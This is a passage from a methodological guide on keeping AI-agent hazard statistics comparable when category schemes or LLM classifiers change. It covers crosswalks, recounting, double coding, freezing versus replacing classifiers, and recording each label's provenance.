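A crosswalk also needs a row for sessions that the old scheme labelled "none". If the source has 10,000 of these and 0.2% belong in X, they add 20 sessions to X that converting only A and B would miss.

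Changing categories gradually avoids much of this work. If the developer divides A into smaller categories that lie wholly within it, the number of sessions with at least one of the new labels continues the old series exactly. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach to customer chats at Oracle. Because reclustering everything makes problems hard to track over time, the system splits only the clusters that have become too broad and merges near-duplicates. It also archives small clusters after 30 days without new cases. A hazard scheme shouldn't retire categories that quickly, since a serious hazard might arise only twice a year.

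### When to recount, bridge or start a new series

The choice depends mainly on what the old logs contain:

| Old records | What to do |
|---|---|
| They contain the facts the new definition needs, and the new classifier can read them | Recount them |
| Only some are still available, or a full recount costs too much | Double-code a random sample from each source and convert the old totals |
| They lack a necessary fact, or the conversion is too uncertain for the decision | Start a new series and mark the break on the chart |

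Recounting is best because it relabels every session, so the totals are also comparable for each group of customers. If the old logs are large, recounting a random sample can be enough. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the text in a comparison. They found that models looked less toxic than they would have under consistent scoring when researchers kept old scores for the prompts but used new ones for the models' replies.

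Before converting old totals, the developer should decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. Suppose the agent may launch only if the hazard arises in less than 0.5% of sessions. If an old rate of 0.30% converts to a range of 0.2% to 0.7%, the true rate could be above or below that limit, so the developer should label more records or run a new pilot.

Developers can't use a classifier's ratio to convert expert estimates, because the experts never used the classifier. They have to ask the experts again, using the new definition.

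### Freezing or replacing the classifier

Freezing the classifier is the simplest way to keep counts comparable over time, and a forecast is hard to check if the classifier changes. Replacing the model can change the results a good deal even if the instructions stay the same. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, three leading models used the same rules to score how exposed jobs are to AI. Their average scores differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement was as low as 57%.

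But a frozen classifier keeps making its known mistakes, and the developer may lose access to it. Sarkar (2026) reports in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* that four of the eight hosted models in one study became unavailable within ten weeks of the measurements. Running an open-weight model on the developer's own hardware avoids the loss of access, and Higton and colleagues' results suggest that its labels can be fully reproducible. But it may be less accurate than the best hosted model.

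A developer can use different classifiers for counting and for protection. The developer should update a monitor that blocks dangerous actions as soon as a better version is ready, since delay could cause harm. The classifier used for statistics can change on a schedule, perhaps once or twice a year, with at least a month in which both versions grade the same sessions. This overlap requires the old version to still be available, so if a provider announces that it will withdraw a model, the developer should grade a sample from every source with both versions before then.

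None of this is possible unless the developer knows which version produced each label. The record for each label should include:

- the model's full identifier, the hosting company and the date
- the complete prompt and settings, including the effort level
- the fields of the log that the classifier received
- the versions of the codebook and category scheme
- the classifier's raw answer, before any software turned it into a label

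A classifier's complete prompt may be longer than its developer realises. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found that Claude's command-line program, by default, added a 17,766-character system prompt and descriptions of 30 tools to a question. An update to such a program could change a classifier's labels even if the model and the developer's own prompt stayed the same.

Double coding also leaves some sessions with two labels, so the developer needs a written rule for which label to use in the published count. Sarkar measured some models more than once and compared two reasonable rules for combining the results. The choice of rule changed the figures for four of the eight models and moved the study's main result by 7 percentage points.
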